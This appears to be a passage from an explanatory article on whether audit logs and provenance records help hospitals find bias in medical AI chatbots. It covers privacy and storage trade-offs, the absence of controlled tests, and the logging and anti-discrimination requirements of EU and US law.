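The logs most useful for finding bias also contain the most private information, because a replay needs the full prompt and a group comparison needs each patient's race and medical history. Ojewale and colleagues advise keeping as little personal text as possible. MedLog can store pointers to the patient's record instead of the text. This keeps the private data in one place, but the pointers work only as long as the record remains available and unchanged.

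Noori and colleagues also suggest keeping MedLog separate from the legal medical record. In the United States, patients' right to see their records might then not cover the log, so the man with chest pain could find it harder to learn what the chatbot had advised. Noori and colleagues do propose letting patients download their AI records, but hospitals would choose whether to offer this.

Noori and colleagues expect full logging to produce gigabytes to terabytes of data per hospital per day. To save space, a hospital could keep detailed entries only for a random sample of answers or for answers that look risky. Keeping only the risky-looking ones would be a poor way to find hidden bias, because the muscle-strain answer looks ordinary and the hospital might discard its entry.

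Reviewing the log also takes time. If a hospital gets 10,000 answers a month and a reviewer spends five minutes on each, reading them all would take about 830 hours, and the reviewer would still miss hidden bias. That time would be better spent on paired audits and group comparisons, which software can largely automate. Adding provenance records to older systems can also be expensive, and Imanov and colleagues leave measuring that cost to future work.

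### Has anyone tested whether logs reduce bias?

No controlled test shows that audit logs or provenance records help hospitals detect bias in language models, or that they reduce it. The Bern pilot was part of a randomized trial, but the trial tests whether the model's alerts help patients. It doesn't compare units that keep logs with units that don't.

Detailed records can expose bias when researchers analyze them, as Obermeyer and colleagues did in 2019 with the risk score. But those researchers were looking for bias and knew how to find it. A hospital that collected the same data without analyzing it would not discover the bias.

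Researchers could test directly whether logs help hospitals find bias by giving several hospitals a model with a known bias to use on simulated patients, so that nobody is harmed. Half the hospitals would get full logs and half only the answers. Researchers could then measure how many hospitals found the bias, how long it took and how many false alarms they raised.

### What European law requires

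The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Companies that supply these systems and organizations that use them, such as hospitals, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

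The new date is December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage. It is August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety approval, which include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. A general chatbot that its maker doesn't sell for medical use may fall into neither group, even if doctors ask it about patients.

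The amended law also allows exceptions. A company that put a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. For high-risk products such as medical devices, the European Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements, including those on logging, where product-safety law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify where this applies.

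The law now also allows hospitals, as well as AI companies, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A paired audit on invented patients can often be done without sensitive data, but comparing real outcomes by ethnicity requires it. For hospitals this is optional, and the new article states that it creates no duty to look for bias.

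### What US law requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device, but Congress exempted certain tools that support doctors' decisions. To be exempt, a tool must, among other conditions, let the doctor independently review the basis for a recommendation, without relying mainly on the software. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, explains that the FDA classifies exempt decision-support tools as "non-device" and regulated ones as "device" software.

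The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version, dated January 29, 2026, replaced one issued on January 6 and isn't legally binding. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling state the intended use, intended patients, required inputs and, in plain language, how the developers built and tested the algorithm. Another firm, Hooper Lundy, says the agency won't enforce device rules for some software that gives only one clinically appropriate recommendation.

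Chest pain would be a difficult case. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a doctor can really review the basis for its advice. A tool that advises on possible heart attacks might therefore need to be regulated as a device.

A tool that meets the FDA's condition could still have a hidden bias, because the condition concerns whether doctors can check the stated reasons, not whether anything else changed the advice. Noori and colleagues also cite the FDA's view that doctors can't feasibly oversee every output of generative AI.

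Two other US rules deal more directly with bias. One, a 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services, required certified health-record software to give users "source attributes" for the predictive tools its developers supply. These include what data trained the tool, whether it uses race as an input and how the developers tested its fairness. Like a model card, they describe the tool rather than any particular answer. In December 2025, the department proposed removing the requirement, so hospitals should check whether their vendors still have to provide this information.

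The other rule, also from 2024, implements the ban on discrimination in Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It requires health organizations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their patient care decision support tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs. They must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Under the rule as issued, these duties took effect in May 2025. The department can revise them, so hospitals should check the current text.

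The rule doesn't require audit logs or paired audits. It is also easier to apply to a risk score with a fixed list of inputs than to a language model. A hospital can check whether race is on the score's list, but a language model's input is whatever the doctor types, which may include the word "Black" in one prompt and not the next.
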